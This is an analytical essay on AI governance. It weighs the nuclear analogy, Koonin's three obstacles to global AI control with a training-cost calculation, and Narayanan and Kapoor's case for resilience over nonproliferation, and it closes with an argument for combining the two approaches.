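Most methods carry over to AI in part. They often work on chips, data centres and companies but fail on weights that have left the developer's control. This gives regulators a reason to spend heavily on preventing theft and to decide about open release before a developer publishes the weights.

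### Can an analogy help without close similarity?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It sorts them into four problem areas: the early development of a powerful technology, international security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The works on domestic regulation were fairly optimistic about adapting existing frameworks. Those on international institutions often discussed an "IAEA for AI" and mostly stressed the limits of that model, because software changes fast and is hard to monitor, private companies dominate the field, and governments disagree about the danger.

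Critics of the analogy point to the same differences. Hatz replies that researchers use the analogy in three ways that do not depend on the two technologies being closely alike.

Researchers have applied older ideas about strategic competition to AI. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutually assured destruction to describe rival states that threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects to deter any of them from seizing a decisive lead. Another group combined models of arms races and patent races, and found that spending on safety could sometimes increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

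The nuclear analogy also offers warnings. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. One study in the review concludes that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage. Another points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy, so it would be a mistake to postpone safety research in the belief that secrecy will preserve a long lead.

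Finally, it makes bold proposals easier to discuss. Governments once seriously considered giving up national control of atomic energy, so a proposal for international control of AI chips has some precedent.

Hatz is right that these uses have value, but they support different conclusions. A concept or a bold idea gives people something to test, and it can be useful even if it fails the test. A warning is an argument from analogy. The failure of the Baruch Plan is evidence about AI only if today's rivals distrust each other for similar reasons, so the warning needs the second premise as much as any recommendation does. The exception is a warning based on a difference between the technologies. Hatz finds this kind in the literature on an "IAEA for AI", where a method succeeded elsewhere because of a feature that AI lacks.

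Hatz also notes that AI may change faster than researchers can study the right precedent. Early works compared AI with nuclear technology in the 1940s, when scientists only suspected that a bomb was possible. More recent works draw on inspection treaties and the regulation of working plants.

### Koonin's three constraints

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) argues that methods borrowed from other technologies will fail to control AI development worldwide. A physicist at the Hoover Institution and a former US under secretary for science, he accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their own borders, but he sees three obstacles to going further.

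Koonin's first obstacle is verification. Nuclear inspectors can visit plants and measure materials, and even a biological weapons programme may have to order suspicious DNA, which suppliers can screen. But a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather, and Koonin writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" for a determined actor. The second obstacle is self-interest, because states keep agreements only when they give up little by doing so, and AI brings military power. The third is that AI's benefits are so broad that doctors, farmers and software developers would all oppose lasting restraint.

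He also rejects supervising AI developers the way regulators supervise banks. A bank has to accept supervision because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but an AI developer could move abroad or publish its weights.

The best reply on verification comes from work that Hatz reviews. Baker argued in 2023 that inspectors could make the problem manageable by concentrating on hardware, and Sastry and colleagues (2024) pointed out that chips are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. A calculation with Koonin's own example supports them. He mentions a model with 70 billion parameters, another word for weights. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so with 15 trillion tokens it would need

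$$6\times(70\times10^{9})\times(15\times10^{12})\approx 6.3\times10^{24}\text{ operations}.$$

That would occupy about 6,300 H100 chips for a month. At $2 per chip per hour, it would cost about $9 million, far more than a typical credit card limit, and the model would still be below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Koonin's description fits someone who adapts an open model much better than someone who builds at the frontier. The supply of chips also gives governments some of the leverage over developers that charters give them over banks, since a developer that moves abroad still needs hardware.

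Koonin's other two points are harder to answer. The US decision to sell H200 chips to China supports what he says about self-interest. Even so, states sometimes accept burdensome limits when each can badly hurt the other, and one study in Hatz's review explains the Non-Proliferation Treaty that way. When Koonin discusses benefits, he compares AI with nuclear weapons, but safeguards were designed for civilian nuclear energy, which many states wanted. Under safeguards, a country could keep its reactors if it accepted inspections. AI's benefits are even wider, so a similar bargain would have to leave nearly all ordinary uses alone.

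Koonin's proposals include confidential disclosure to the US government, stronger defences for infrastructure and model weights, research into how models work internally, and narrow agreements on issues such as AI-designed biological weapons. He also wants the United States to stay ahead in AI. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that development cannot be contained, because a lead is worth little if rivals can copy or imitate each model within months. But most of his argument concerns global control, and a rule requiring American developers to protect their weights can work even if no other country signs a treaty.

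### Resilience instead of denial

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. Denial, which they call nonproliferation, tries to keep powerful AI away from dangerous people. They argue that it is brittle because the knowledge is already widespread and training is getting cheaper, so governments would have to keep tightening their controls, and a single leak or technical advance could defeat them all at once. Denial also leaves the market to a few companies, so many users depend on the same model and are exposed to the same flaws. Resilience spreads the defences out, for example by fixing software, protecting hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these measures also help against human attackers.

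Narayanan and Kapoor have a good precedent in software security. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found flaws faster than any human. Defenders used these tools to repair their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this did not go smoothly, since for a time teenagers could bring down major websites.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers are unusual because even developers cannot predict them. He concludes that governments may have to stop companies from releasing some products. Kapoor and Narayanan ask where such powers would end, and whether they would extend to open models or to researchers who want to work abroad. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that resilience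 requires many agencies to cooperate and spend money, which the US government does badly.

Some critics accept the policy but reject the reasoning behind it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI is far more than another tool, and that defenders therefore must not slow down while their adversaries speed up.

A more serious problem for resilience is that repairs can help attackers. Software projects often publish a fix in their code before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.3, had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The defenders had found the flaws first, as resilience requires, but their users were still exposed until the update arrived. Faster updates would prevent much of this exposure for browsers, but hospitals and power stations often cannot update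 so quickly.

There is a similar difficulty in biology. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on screening DNA orders, but Koonin warns that AI could help people design sequences that screening against existing databases would miss. Resilience also helps least where the first attack could kill thousands of people, because improvements made afterwards come too late to save them.

Denial and resilience work better together than either does alone. Suppose a new model can break into software that hospitals use, and the hospitals need nine months to replace that software. If the developer releases the model to everyone immediately, the hospitals are exposed for nine months. If the developer warns them and withholds the model, and open models catch up six months later, the hospitals are exposed for three months. But if they don't act on the warning, withholding the model only delays the attacks by six months.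 Frazier's proposal combines the two approaches, with controls on the most dangerous abilities and a funded programme to harden infrastructure. The hardening has to start first because it needs more people to act than the controls do.
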